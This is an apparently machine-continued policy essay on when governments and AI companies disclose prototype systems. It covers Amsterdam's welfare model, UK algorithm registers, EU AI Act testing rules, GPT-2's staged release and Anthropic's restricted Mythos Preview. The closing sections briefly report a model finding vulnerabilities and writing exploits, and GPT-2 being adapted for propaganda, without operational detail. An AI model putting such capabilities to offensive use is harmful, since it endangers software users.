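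The consultation came late for a discussion of the city's goals. Staff had already spent two years working on how to choose which applications to investigate, and they brought the Participation Council a plan for doing that. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought claimants had bigger problems, including the cost of living and constant demands for paperwork. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. The city could have considered these alternatives most easily in 2019.

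However, the city did not test the model on recent applications until May 2022. That summer would have been a good time for the elected council to vote. The council would have had the Participation Council's advice and the test results, including the evidence against the caseworkers, and the model had not yet affected any applications. Instead, the city spent the following months correcting the model and told the elected council only when the pilot was about to begin.

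The city's openness with journalists did not expose the unfinished system to premature scrutiny. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in 2023, officials handed everything over at once and offered a meeting, according to its report *The Limits of Ethical AI*. They later ran the reporters' tests on data that privacy law barred them from sharing. The detailed account of the model's failures appeared in June 2025, long after the project had ended. It was unflattering, and a city that had refused to cooperate might have avoided some of the criticism. Rotterdam, for example, admitted that it had never tested its own welfare model for bias against vulnerable groups.

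The pilot did reveal problems that earlier discussion could not have. The Participation Council had predicted discrimination, and de Zwart had warned that correcting one bias might leave others. But nobody seems to have expected the model to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, or to flag a quarter of all applicants when it was meant to reduce investigations.

The city may not have needed live applications to find this out. In 2022 it had tested the first model on old applications and re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for anyone. It could have tested the corrected model the same way on several months of newer applications, while caseworkers kept making the actual decisions. That would probably have exposed both the reversed bias and the excess flags. The city still needed a live pilot to learn how staff would respond to the scores, for example whether a flag would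 make them look harder for faults in an application.

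## AI prototypes at two British benefits agencies

Amsterdam explained its abandoned algorithm more fully than most governments have. Most prototypes are dropped before anyone outside the agency has heard of them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit and several disability benefits, has argued that publishing too soon would mislead people. Social Security Scotland, a much smaller agency that pays the benefits Scotland controls, listed a staff chatbot on a public register while the software was still running on a supplier's laptop.

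### Records from the pilot onwards

Britain's central government has its own algorithm register, based on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Officials describe each tool on a standard template, and the government publishes the record on its website. The scheme began in November 2021 and became compulsory for departments in February 2024.

The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for a tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect them. A tool can significantly influence a decision without making it, for example by scoring cases for an official to look at. Whether a tool needs a record depends more on its use than on the software. A program that reads old handwritten documents for an archive needs no record, but the same program may need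 one if it reads application forms, because applicants with untidy writing could lose out. A chatbot on a government website needs a record, while one that answers civil servants' IT questions does not.

The duty begins when a tool reaches its pilot, though teams are welcome to submit records for earlier stages. The earlier guidance, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), was slightly less open. It advised teams to start filling in the template during design but to keep the record inside the organisation until the pilot. If a tool never reached that stage, teams were not expected to publish its record. One sentence limited publication to tools in production, which contradicted the passages on pilots. A team could therefore mark a tool as an "idea" on the template, but nobody outside government would see the entry.

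There is some doubt about which pilots need a record. In the press release that accompanied the policy, *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions*, the government promised records for tools it was piloting "publicly" or already running. A trial in which only staff see the software might not count as public, even if they use it on real claims. The policy itself has no such qualification, so a staff trial that influences decisions presumably needs a record.

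Officials have to think about disclosure somewhat before the public hears about a tool. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department seeking approval for high-risk digital spending must explain how it is meeting, or plans to meet, the commitment to publish a record. A department that answers "no" must give its reasons but can still get the money. The answer goes to the people who control spending, so a citizens' group would not normally learn of a planned purchase from it.

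When a department retires a tool that has a record, it must mark the record as retired. This duty does not cover tools that never had a record, so a department need not publicly disclose a prototype that fails before its pilot. By contrast, some Dutch agencies list algorithms that are still in development.

### A slow start

Departments were slow to publish even the records they were required to publish. The register held 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, according to Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), so the scheme had produced about six in its first two and a half years. The DWP was in the first group of departments covered by the compulsory rule, whose rollout started in March 2024, but it did not publish its first record until 10 February 2025.

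The pace then improved, and the register had 125 records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Departments had also met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for all relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. The target excluded the agencies attached to departments and any tools that departments had started using or discovered since March.

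Writing a record takes three to five hours once a team has the information, according to the older guidance. The reviews that follow take longer. The team running the tool, the senior official responsible for it and the press office must all approve the text, and sometimes a minister must too. The central ATRS team then checks it for plain language and missing fields.

A delay of a few months matters a great deal when a pilot triggers disclosure. In a hypothetical case, the DWP tests a tool on real claims from March to June and needs six months to clear the record. The record would nominally count as disclosure at the pilot stage, but it would appear in September, three months after the pilot ended. By then, a claimant whose letter the tool summarised badly in April may have missed the deadline for challenging the decision.

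*Designing transparency for government AI* also gives a reason to act earlier than the rule requires. It suggests that if governments had shared information and worked with the public during development and testing, they could have reduced some of the harm from scandals such as the one over the algorithm that estimated British pupils' exam grades in 2020. A record due only at the pilot does little to inform or involve the public during those stages.

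### At least six dropped prototypes

The DWP had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes by January 2025, according to an Independent article that followed up a Guardian report (Toth, 2025, *AI use for welfare system in doubt as scale of DWP setbacks*). They included tools to improve staff training and jobcentres, speed up disability payments and modernise communications. One, A-cubed, would have helped work coaches, who support jobseekers, find advice quickly. Another, Aigent, summarised the evidence in claims for personal independence payment, a disability benefit, so that staff could include it in decision letters.

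The department itself had publicised both tools, as recently as November 2024, as examples of how AI could support its staff. Mel Stride, the minister in charge until summer 2024, had boasted of seating his AI team outside his office. The Big Issue reported that A-cubed "will trawl thousands of pieces of guidance" for work coaches. Yet none of the department's current projects was on the algorithm register when the news broke, according to Tech Monitor.

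People had therefore heard about two prototypes early, but had heard only good news. They learned what the tools were supposed to achieve, but little about the errors, the data or when the department would decide whether to continue. This weakens the claim that the public cannot cope with hearing about unfinished tools. It was also poor publicity, because dropping A-cubed would hardly have been news if the department had described it as an experiment that it might drop in the autumn.

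A government spokesperson replied that proofs of concept are deliberately short, that "not all projects are expected to become long-term" and that officials can use what they learn from them. This is a reasonable defence of dropping prototypes, since a department that kept every prototype would probably be trying too little or failing to stop the bad ones. Laura Gilbert, who directed the government's Incubator for AI, had already written on its public blog about "false starts", so officials were willing to discuss failure in general. Neither the reply nor the blog explains why they could not publish a short description of each experiment.

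*Successfully embedding AI in public services will require public oversight*, by the British innovation charity Nesta, accepts that some trials will lead nowhere. But it argues that the government's earlier failures, including a Home Office algorithm for visa applications, showed the need for more public involvement. Aigent is an example of where this could have helped. Many disabilities vary from day to day, and a summary might mention a claimant's good days but omit the bad ones. A disability adviser could have raised this risk after reading a one-paragraph description of the tool, before anyone used it on a claim. The department may well have thought of it too, but no public record shows whether it did.

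The angriest criticism was about Whitemail, a tool the department had kept. It scans letters to the department, which receives about 25,000 a day, to find vulnerable people who need help quickly. An internal data protection assessment concluded that the people whose letters it scanned "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Meagan Levin of Turn2us, a charity for people in financial difficulty, called this "deeply troubling", because the letters can contain medical and financial details. The argument for delaying disclosure does not justify silence about Whitemail, because the department was already using it on real letters.

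A rule like San Diego's, which requires disclosure before a purchase, would not easily cover prototypes of this kind. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, lists a one-year, £9 million contract between the DWP and IBM that began on 15 September 2025. The contract covers the search for new technology, proofs of concept, the first versions of products and the maintenance of live ones. The notice shows that the department will run experiments but does not identify them, so the department has already bought the work by the time a particular experiment is named.

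### A request for the names

On 29 January 2025, two days after the Independent's article, someone asked the DWP for a list of all the AI tools it planned to put on the register, any document giving a timetable, and any assessment of why the department had not yet complied with the rules. The department refused to release the list and said it had no timetable or assessment. The requester complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Freedom of Information Act. The Commissioner's *Decision notice* (2025), dated 24 September, sets out both sides and contains the fullest official argument against premature disclosure in this dispute.

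The department relied on section 22 of the Act, which lets a public body withhold information that it already intends to publish. The Commissioner had to ask four questions:

1. Did the department intend to publish the information at some future date?
2. Did it already intend to do so when the request arrived?
3. Was it reasonable to withhold the information until then?
4. Did the public interest favour withholding it or releasing it?

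The department needs a settled intention to publish, but not a fixed publication date. The DWP's documents proved this intention for nearly every tool on the list by showing that it had decided before the request that each one required a record. The exception was Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching. The department had published that record 12 days after the request and before it replied, so the name was no longer awaiting publication. The requester could already find it on the register, and the Commissioner did not order the department to release it again.

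The dispute was therefore mostly about the third question. The DWP said that its staff check every record, and may change or add to the text, before a senior manager approves it. It wanted to choose when to publish, once it was confident that the information was clear and not misleading. It argued that people might misunderstand anything released sooner, and did not think that adding an explanation would prevent this. The department also pointed out that the law sets no deadline for publication, and blamed some of the delay on changes in government operations, which the Commissioner took to mean the 2024 election.

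The worry about misunderstanding is partly justified. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, the record the department eventually published, describes software that sorts letters into nine themes and lists people who may be vulnerable, for example because of domestic violence or suicidal thoughts. A human then decides whether to act. A claimant who saw only the words "Vulnerability Scanner" on a list might imagine something more sinister and might stop telling the department about her problems. But one sentence of explanation would deal with most of that risk. Newspapers had also described Whitemail two days before the request, so by staying silent the department left claimants with only the critics' account.

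The DWP had used another argument when it reviewed its own refusal in March. It told the requester that the information was at an early stage and that some of the tools were only proofs of concept, which it might never put into use. This is the usual argument for late disclosure, but the Commissioner asked how proofs of concept were relevant when the requester wanted only the tools that the department planned to register. The DWP conceded that tools still at the concept stage would not have been in its plan and that it should not have mentioned them.

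The Commissioner therefore never decided whether a department may keep its proofs of concept secret. Section 22 would be a poor defence of that secrecy, because it protects only information that a public body intends to publish. If someone asked the DWP for a list of every current prototype, the department would need another exemption for those it had no plans to register. But it would have a better practical argument than it had here, since some of those prototypes would be abandoned.

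The Commissioner accepted that a department may plan and manage its publications, but the request was for a list of names, and the internal checks applied to the full records. He was not persuaded that a list would need enough explanation to undermine those checks. Some of the tools were already in use and others were close to going out to tender, and he thought the public had a right to scrutinise them and understand what they meant for privacy. The records were due to appear piecemeal, with no end date. The Commissioner's guidance treats a delay as more reasonable the closer publication is, and he found that an indefinite delay was unreasonable and not "fair to all concerned". Section 22 therefore did not apply, and he did not need to rule separately on the public interest.

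He ordered the department to disclose the names within 30 days unless it appealed. Almost eight months had passed since the request. The list had taken the department little work to prepare, because it already existed and officials had given the Commissioner a copy during the investigation.

The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* could have supported the same conclusion, although the Commissioner did not use it that way. The DWP cited the policy's general rule that departments need not publish anything that freedom of information law would let them withhold. But the policy also lists exemptions in that law that do not apply to ATRS records, including section 22. This exclusion makes sense, because otherwise a department could avoid ever publishing a record by saying that it meant to publish it later.

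One of the tools the requester mentioned was the Universal Credit Advances model, which assesses the risk of fraud when new claimants ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. It affected about a million people in one year, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a summary by the campaign group Big Brother Watch of its own research. In the DWP's annual report, officials wrote that a fairness analysis of the model raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, but they did not publish the results. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* explains that they were afraid of helping fraudsters understand the model. That fear might justify withholding the model's risk factors and perhaps some of the test results, but not the name of a model the department had already discussed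 in its annual report. The DWP has since published a record for it.

The request and the parliamentary record both suggest that the department could disclose tools earlier than the rules require. In April 2025 a minister, Andrew Western, told parliament that officials were finalising records for existing tools and for "tools being considered for future deployment", as quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025). The list that the Commissioner saw included tools not yet put out to tender, so officials evidently knew before the purchase that these tools would need records. They could have published the names then, with a sentence on each and the expected tender date, and added the full records once the tools had suppliers and test results. Claimants' groups could then have commented before the department signed the contracts.

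### A chatbot on Scotland's register

Client advisers at Social Security Scotland answer claimants' questions by phone and web chat, and have to search long guidance documents while someone waits. To help them, the agency worked with IBM on a chatbot that could answer advisers' questions from the guidance. The agency entered the project on Scotland's public AI register as a proof of concept, according to its report on the trial, *Agent assist AI bot*.

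The agency gave the chatbot only information that was already public and did not connect it to its own systems. Its content designers checked the answers. A researcher also asked 11 colleagues from operational teams to try the chatbot on invented scenarios, and no claimant's case depended on the results.

The chatbot made several kinds of mistakes. When asked two similar questions about Scottish Child Payment, it explained the steps for kinship care (where relatives or friends look after a child) in only one answer, although both needed them. When told that a claimant was on the phone, it recommended that the claimant contact the agency. It also mixed up the rules for different benefits, and many of its answers were too long to use during a call. The designers improved it by adding instructions, such as to use at most 15 words per sentence and to ask which benefit the adviser meant, but the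 platform limited how many they could add.

The staff who tried it were still enthusiastic. Many hoped it would solve their problems with the guidance, though the report points out that those problems came largely from the guidance itself and the agency's processes. The agency concluded that a chatbot covering all its guidance was too complex to take on. It recommended looking into smaller uses, such as finding the right letter or calculating a deadline. In 2025 the agency confirmed that the chatbot had never gone live.

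The British policy would not have required a record for this chatbot, which never reached a pilot. It might not have required one later either, since a staff chatbot that only finds information can fall outside the policy. Claimants still had a clear interest in it, because someone may fail to apply for money she is owed if an adviser reads out a wrong answer. The report also raises the question of how the agency would store the chatbot's answers, so that a tribunal could later see what guidance an adviser had received on a particular day. A welfare rights adviser could have helped with this, and the storage would have been much easier to build in at the start than after release.

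The register entry gave people outside the agency a chance to influence the project while everything could still change, but there is no sign that anyone did. The report contains the opinions of staff but none from claimants or readers of the register, and the agency abandoned the full chatbot because of what its own tests had found. Listing the chatbot on the register did not stop the agency from testing it, writing frankly about its faults or dropping it.

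The entry may have been more useful afterwards, because it is much easier to ask for a prototype's test results when you know that the prototype exists. In August 2025 someone asked the agency for error reports, complaints and internal reviews of two AI systems. One was the chatbot, which the requester knew by its official name, Client Advisor Knowledge Assist, perhaps from the register. Social Security Scotland's *Issues relating to AI Document Understanding and Client Advisor Knowledge Assist systems* (2025) records the reply a month later. The agency had no error logs or complaints because the chatbot had never gone live, but it released the report on the trial with only the staff's personal details removed. In England, a requester had to wait nearly eight months for an order to release a list of names.

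Scotland had an easier case, however. Its chatbot used public guidance and invented scenarios, whereas Aigent was meant to summarise disabled people's evidence. An entry on a fraud detection tool would probably attract more hostility than one on a tool for finding documents, and more attempts to exploit it. The DWP is also larger and appears in the newspapers far more often. The muted reaction to one entry from a small agency does not prove that the department would get the same response if it listed everything it tried.

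A-cubed is a closer match, because it too was supposed to find guidance for staff who advise the public. Scotland's experience is a good reason to doubt that a public entry for such a tool would do much harm. An entry might also help other agencies. Social Security Scotland knew that the DWP was developing a similar chatbot, and recommended that any future work draw on what the department had already done. The two agencies can share such lessons privately, but a council or hospital considering the same idea may not know whom to ask. A public entry for A-cubed, with a few lines on why the department dropped it, could have saved them from running their own trial.

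## Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

Britain's rules require a public record once a tool reaches its pilot. Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, a company that wants to pilot a high-risk AI system on real people has to tell a regulator and ask those people for consent, but everyone else may hear nothing until the system is ready for use.

Many AI systems for hiring, welfare benefits, credit and policing are high-risk under the Act. The organisation that develops a system is its "provider" and an organisation that uses it is a "deployer", so a city that builds and uses its own welfare algorithm is both. General-purpose models come under separate rules. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some duties and rewrote others. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital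 Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current wording.

### Testing on people who have agreed

The Act does not regulate laboratory experiments before release, but it does regulate testing in real-world conditions. Under Article 60, a provider may run such a test at any time before release, as follows:

1. The provider writes a plan covering the test's aims, methods, location, participants and length, and sends it to the national regulator.
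2. The regulator approves or rejects the plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow approval by silence.
3. The provider registers the test in an EU database under an identification number.
4. Each participant gives informed consent before taking part.
5. The test runs for up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the regulator and explains why.

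Before participants agree, Article 61 requires that they be told details including the test's purpose, how long they will take part, any inconvenience, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or ignored. They receive a dated copy of their consent with the test's identification number and a contact address. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can have their personal data deleted, though withdrawing does not undo what the provider has already done.

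The passers-by scanned by cameras in New Orleans had no such choice. But consent means less when someone needs something from the organisation asking for it. No applicant refused Smart Check in Amsterdam, and a job applicant may suspect that refusing will count against her, despite any assurances on the form. If many people refuse, the test becomes less informative. For example, older applicants who distrust the software may stay out, and the provider then learns little about how the software treats them.

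The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A hospital testing software that ranks job applications can ignore the ranking before it invites anyone to interview, but it can do little for a nurse it wrongly rejected once it has given the job to someone else. To meet this condition, the hospital would probably need staff to read every application and use the ranking only for comparison.

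The police may test a system without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the people involved and that their personal data is deleted afterwards. A force might test software that rates the reliability of witness statements without telling the witnesses, but it could not drop a case because of a low rating. But people who do not know about a test cannot complain that it harmed them, so the regulator has to notice any harm. Police tests also go into a secure section of the database, with no summary of the testing plan.

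### The closed database entry

The database entry for an ordinary test contains the identification number, the names and contact details of the organisations involved, a brief description of the system and its purpose, a summary of the plan, and a note if the provider suspends or ends the test. Under Article 71, only regulators and the European Commission can read the entry unless the provider agrees to make it public.

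The provider reports the final outcome and any serious incident to the national regulator, but does not have to tell the public about either. If software turns out to reject qualified women and the company drops it, the regulator will know and the participants may find out, but a hospital elsewhere considering a similar product will not know. The consent form gives each participant the test's number, but a journalist who got the number from a participant could not use it to look up the entry.

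A provider with nothing to hide can make its entry public with almost no downside. A city testing its own algorithm would have good reason to do so, especially if it already belongs to a public register.

The Act treats some other systems more openly, letting people read about them before they are finished. In a regulatory sandbox, a developer works on a system under a regulator's supervision. If a sandbox project reuses personal data collected for another purpose, the regulator must publish a short summary of the project, its objectives and its expected results, with an exception for sensitive police and border work.

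### Duties before and at first use

Several other duties begin when the system is nearly ready. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. These are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services and, for certain uses such as credit scoring, banks and insurers. Ordinary private employers are not covered. The assessment describes who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system and how anyone can complain. The deployer sends the results to the regulator, but Article 27 does not require it to ask the affected people for their views. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

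An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. For hiring software, this duty clearly covers staff who apply for promotion. It is less clear whether the duty covers recruiters, since the software changes their work but does not rank them. Countries may keep or pass laws that are more favourable to workers, so works councils in some countries may learn about a system much earlier.

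The provider must register the finished system in the public part of the database before release. The entry includes the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available and its instructions for use. Its status can be on the market, withdrawn or recalled. Unlike the Dutch register, the database has no status for a system in development. A public body must also register its own use of the system, with summaries of its assessments. At this stage too, systems for policing and migration go into the secure section.

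Some systems in sensitive fields pose little risk, such as a program that only converts CVs to a standard format. Their providers can declare them not high-risk but must still register them. Since the Omnibus, providers no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries involved. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, states that the aim was to make registration cheaper and more proportionate. The saving is probably small, since providers must write down their reasoning anyway. Outsiders have also lost the part of the entry that would best help them challenge a provider's declaration.

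Finally, a deployer that uses a high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people. The Act sets no deadline for this notice, although it requires that people learn they are talking to a chatbot by their first interaction. An employer could perhaps wait until the rejection letter to tell applicants that it used software to rank them, although data protection law may require it to tell them sooner.

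### A hiring system from test to first use

Suppose a company develops software to rank applications for nursing jobs, tests it with a public hospital and then sells it to that hospital. The dates in the first column are invented. The last column gives the date each duty begins to apply.

| Date | Event | Who learns about the system | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | The company submits its testing plan | The national regulator | 2 August 2026 |
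| February 2028 | The company registers the test | Regulators and the Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| March to August 2028 | The company and the hospital run the test | Applicants, when asked for consent | 2 August 2026 |
| January 2029 | The company registers the finished system and puts it on sale | Anyone who searches the database | 2 August 2026, though perhaps 2 December 2027 in effect |
| February 2029 | The hospital assesses effects on fundamental rights | The regulator | 2 December 2027 |
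| February 2029 | The hospital registers its use | Anyone who searches the database | As for the company's registration |
| February 2029 | The hospital informs workers and their representatives | Staff and unions | 2 December 2027 |
| March 2029 | The hospital starts using the system | Applicants, through a notice | 2 December 2027 |

The regulator learns about the software a year before the public does. By the time the public entry appears, the hospital has worked with the company for six months and may already have agreed to buy the product. Unlike New York's surveillance law, the Act sets no minimum notice period, so the company could register and start selling on the same day.

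An ordinary private employer that bought the same software, such as a carmaker hiring nurses for its factories, would normally have to inform its workers and applicants, but it would not have to assess effects on fundamental rights or register its use. A private clinic might have to make that assessment, because health care can count as a public service.

It is unclear whether a company releasing hiring software before December 2027 must register it. The registration requirement has formally applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems and registration is in a later section. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

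A company could also avoid most of these duties by releasing its product early. Under the Omnibus, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. European Union legislators explain in a recital that selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same model. If the company sold one copy in November 2027, it might supply private clinics for years without their applicants ever getting a notice under the Act. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for software, since a company that keeps improving its product will probably make a significant design change eventually.

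### People affected without taking part

Applicants who refuse to join the hospital's test still compete for the same jobs, but they know about the test. Nurses who will apply next year are unaware of it, as are most of the groups that could speak for them. Unions might argue that the duty to inform workers begins with the test, because the duty covers "using" a system as well as putting it into service. The company could reply that a test is not yet ordinary use.

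The gap is wider for products that move around in public. The Omnibus added Article 60a, which allows countries to authorise real-world tests of AI in products such as vehicles, aircraft and machinery. Negotiators were still revising the article in April 2026, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026). A country that wants such tests must first adopt rules for them that include an agreed plan, consent and the same time limits. The compulsory safeguards do not include the database entry or the condition that decisions be reversible. Leaving out reversibility is sensible because some physical actions, such as a car braking, cannot be undone.

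The Act requires consent from the "subjects" of a test, and the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu limits these to people who participate. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a test vehicle is exposed to its mistakes but is probably not a participant. The Act does not require signs on the vehicle or a notice to residents, though national rules could.

### Arguments about the closed entry

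The legislators allowed real-world tests to help providers develop systems and bring them to market faster. They added consent and the other guarantees because testing could affect individuals. When they extended testing to more products in the Omnibus, they again cited innovation. They also noted that the Act had proved more burdensome than expected, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

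Companies have commercial reasons to prefer a closed entry. Competitors would learn from an open one what a company was building, and with whom, perhaps a year before release. A start-up with a single product could also lose customers over a failed test that a large company would survive. A better argument for secrecy is that real-world testing is optional, so public entries could lead some companies to test only on old data and release products that they understood less well.

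A union or civil rights group could reply that individual consent cannot replace public debate. Discrimination usually shows up in statistics that a single applicant never sees. She can withdraw from the test, but she cannot find out whether the software marks down career breaks, or get it changed. An organisation that represents nurses could raise the question if it knew about the test. Cath and Jansen's complaint about governments that build first and ask forgiveness later applies less here, because participants give permission. But nobody outside the company, the hospital and the regulator has discussed whether the hospital should use software to rank nurses at all.

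The commercial arguments justify keeping the testing plan confidential, but they are much weaker reasons for concealing that the test exists. Legislators could make the number, the names and the brief description public while keeping the plan's summary confidential. Competitors would probably learn little more from these than they could from participants, since nothing in Articles 60 and 61 requires participants to keep the test confidential. Premature scrutiny is also less of a concern at this stage than it is for a rough prototype, because the system is already being tried on job applicants.

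### Rules that are still untried

The testing rules have applied only since August 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a regulator has approved any tests, because the entries are not public. There may be few approved tests so far. Until December 2027, a company can release hiring software without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so it has little reason to ask for permission to test it first. Tests under Article 60a cannot begin in a country that has not adopted its own rules.

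The duties to assess effects on fundamental rights and to inform workers and applicants will not apply to hiring systems for another year. Nobody yet knows whether hospitals will write useful summaries of their assessments or copy the provider's, or how often plans will be approved because an authority did not respond within 30 days. The European Union gave the slow creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and an understaffed authority could easily miss the deadline. A test could then begin before anyone outside the company and its partners has read the plan.

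## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, announced before general release

Under the EU's testing rules, a regulator can know about an AI system for a year before the public does. Two American AI companies have instead announced models before most people could use them. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which writes text, in February 2019, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at breaking into software, in April 2026. Both were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

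The companies had already trained these models, so the public learned about them too late to influence their design. The companies could still decide who would get each model, when, and with what safeguards. That decision is hard to reverse if a company publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies.

### GPT-2 in four stages

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, or weights.

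OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It published samples of the model's writing, a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

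OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped that withholding the full model would mean fewer did so at first and would give everyone more time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. In May it adopted a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects in between.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Share of full size | What else OpenAI published |
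|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and samples |
| May | 355 million | 23% | A large set of outputs, for research on detecting them |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First results from outside researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector, and a model card describing the model's biases and other limits |

Starting in May, partners in AI and security could study the two largest versions of GPT-2. By August OpenAI was working with Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a centre that studies terrorism at the Middlebury Institute. It also invited organisations that language models might affect to get in touch through an online form. The invitation appeared in an update to a technical blog post, so a school or local newspaper would have seen it only if someone there was reading those updates.

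### What OpenAI's monitoring found

The Cornell researchers tested whether people believed GPT-2's news articles. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

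Three months later, OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports Cornell's credibility scores as 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI was more inclined to release the largest because it scored only slightly higher than the one before. But if a company compares each version only with the last, several small increases can add up to a large one.

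The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on. In August it had estimated that a useful detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If a newspaper received 10,000 comments, 100 of them written by GPT-2, a detector that was wrong 5% of the time would catch 95 of those but would also wrongly flag 495 comments written by human readers.

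By November OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no cases of it, and acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The danger may have been small, or the delay may have helped. There was also less misuse to find while the most capable version was unavailable.

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Two teams, one at the AI company Hugging Face, had explicitly copied the staged approach. The chip maker NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. By November others had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was finishing its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

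*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey, describes staged release as an attempt to make time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The survey does not settle whether society used that time, but researchers clearly did. Staged release also depends on keeping the later stages secure. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion first offered it only through a website, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

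### The charge of publicity

Many researchers disliked the announcement. François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, was among those who called it a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Other researchers could not fully check the results without the model. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to the company's unsupported hints of danger. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* noted that the decision had prompted many news stories about AI too dangerous to release.

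The Gradient also ran a defence, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that faking media had never been so easy and that AI research could not continue for long if developers ignored how people might misuse their models.

Nobody can determine OpenAI's motives from the outside, and a sincere warning attracts publicity too. EFF's complaint about evidence is easier to assess. In February OpenAI had samples and a list of possible abuses, but the studies of credibility and propaganda came months later. OpenAI could have done more of that work before announcing GPT-2, but the public would then have learned about the model later.

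### Mythos Preview and the leaked announcement

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, now runs Anthropic. The company's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the official announcement.

The public found out sooner, by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable. Its publishing software made uploads public by default. In one file, a draft announcement, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and said it planned to give it to defenders first. Anthropic blamed human error, closed off the files and confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

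The files also included plans for an invitation-only retreat at an English manor, where the heads of European companies would try unreleased Claude features. The reasons for giving them early access had little to do with security.

The leak gave everyone else 12 days' extra notice. It is hard to identify any harm from it, and the plan Anthropic announced on 7 April closely resembled the draft. But readers could do little with the news because they could not use the model or find out which software was at risk.

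### Project Glasswing

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a method of using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often write the exploits without help. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, but gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

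Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview's abilities, tests and risks. Developers normally publish such an account when people can already use the model. Anthropic also gave details of several software vulnerabilities that maintainers had fixed. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

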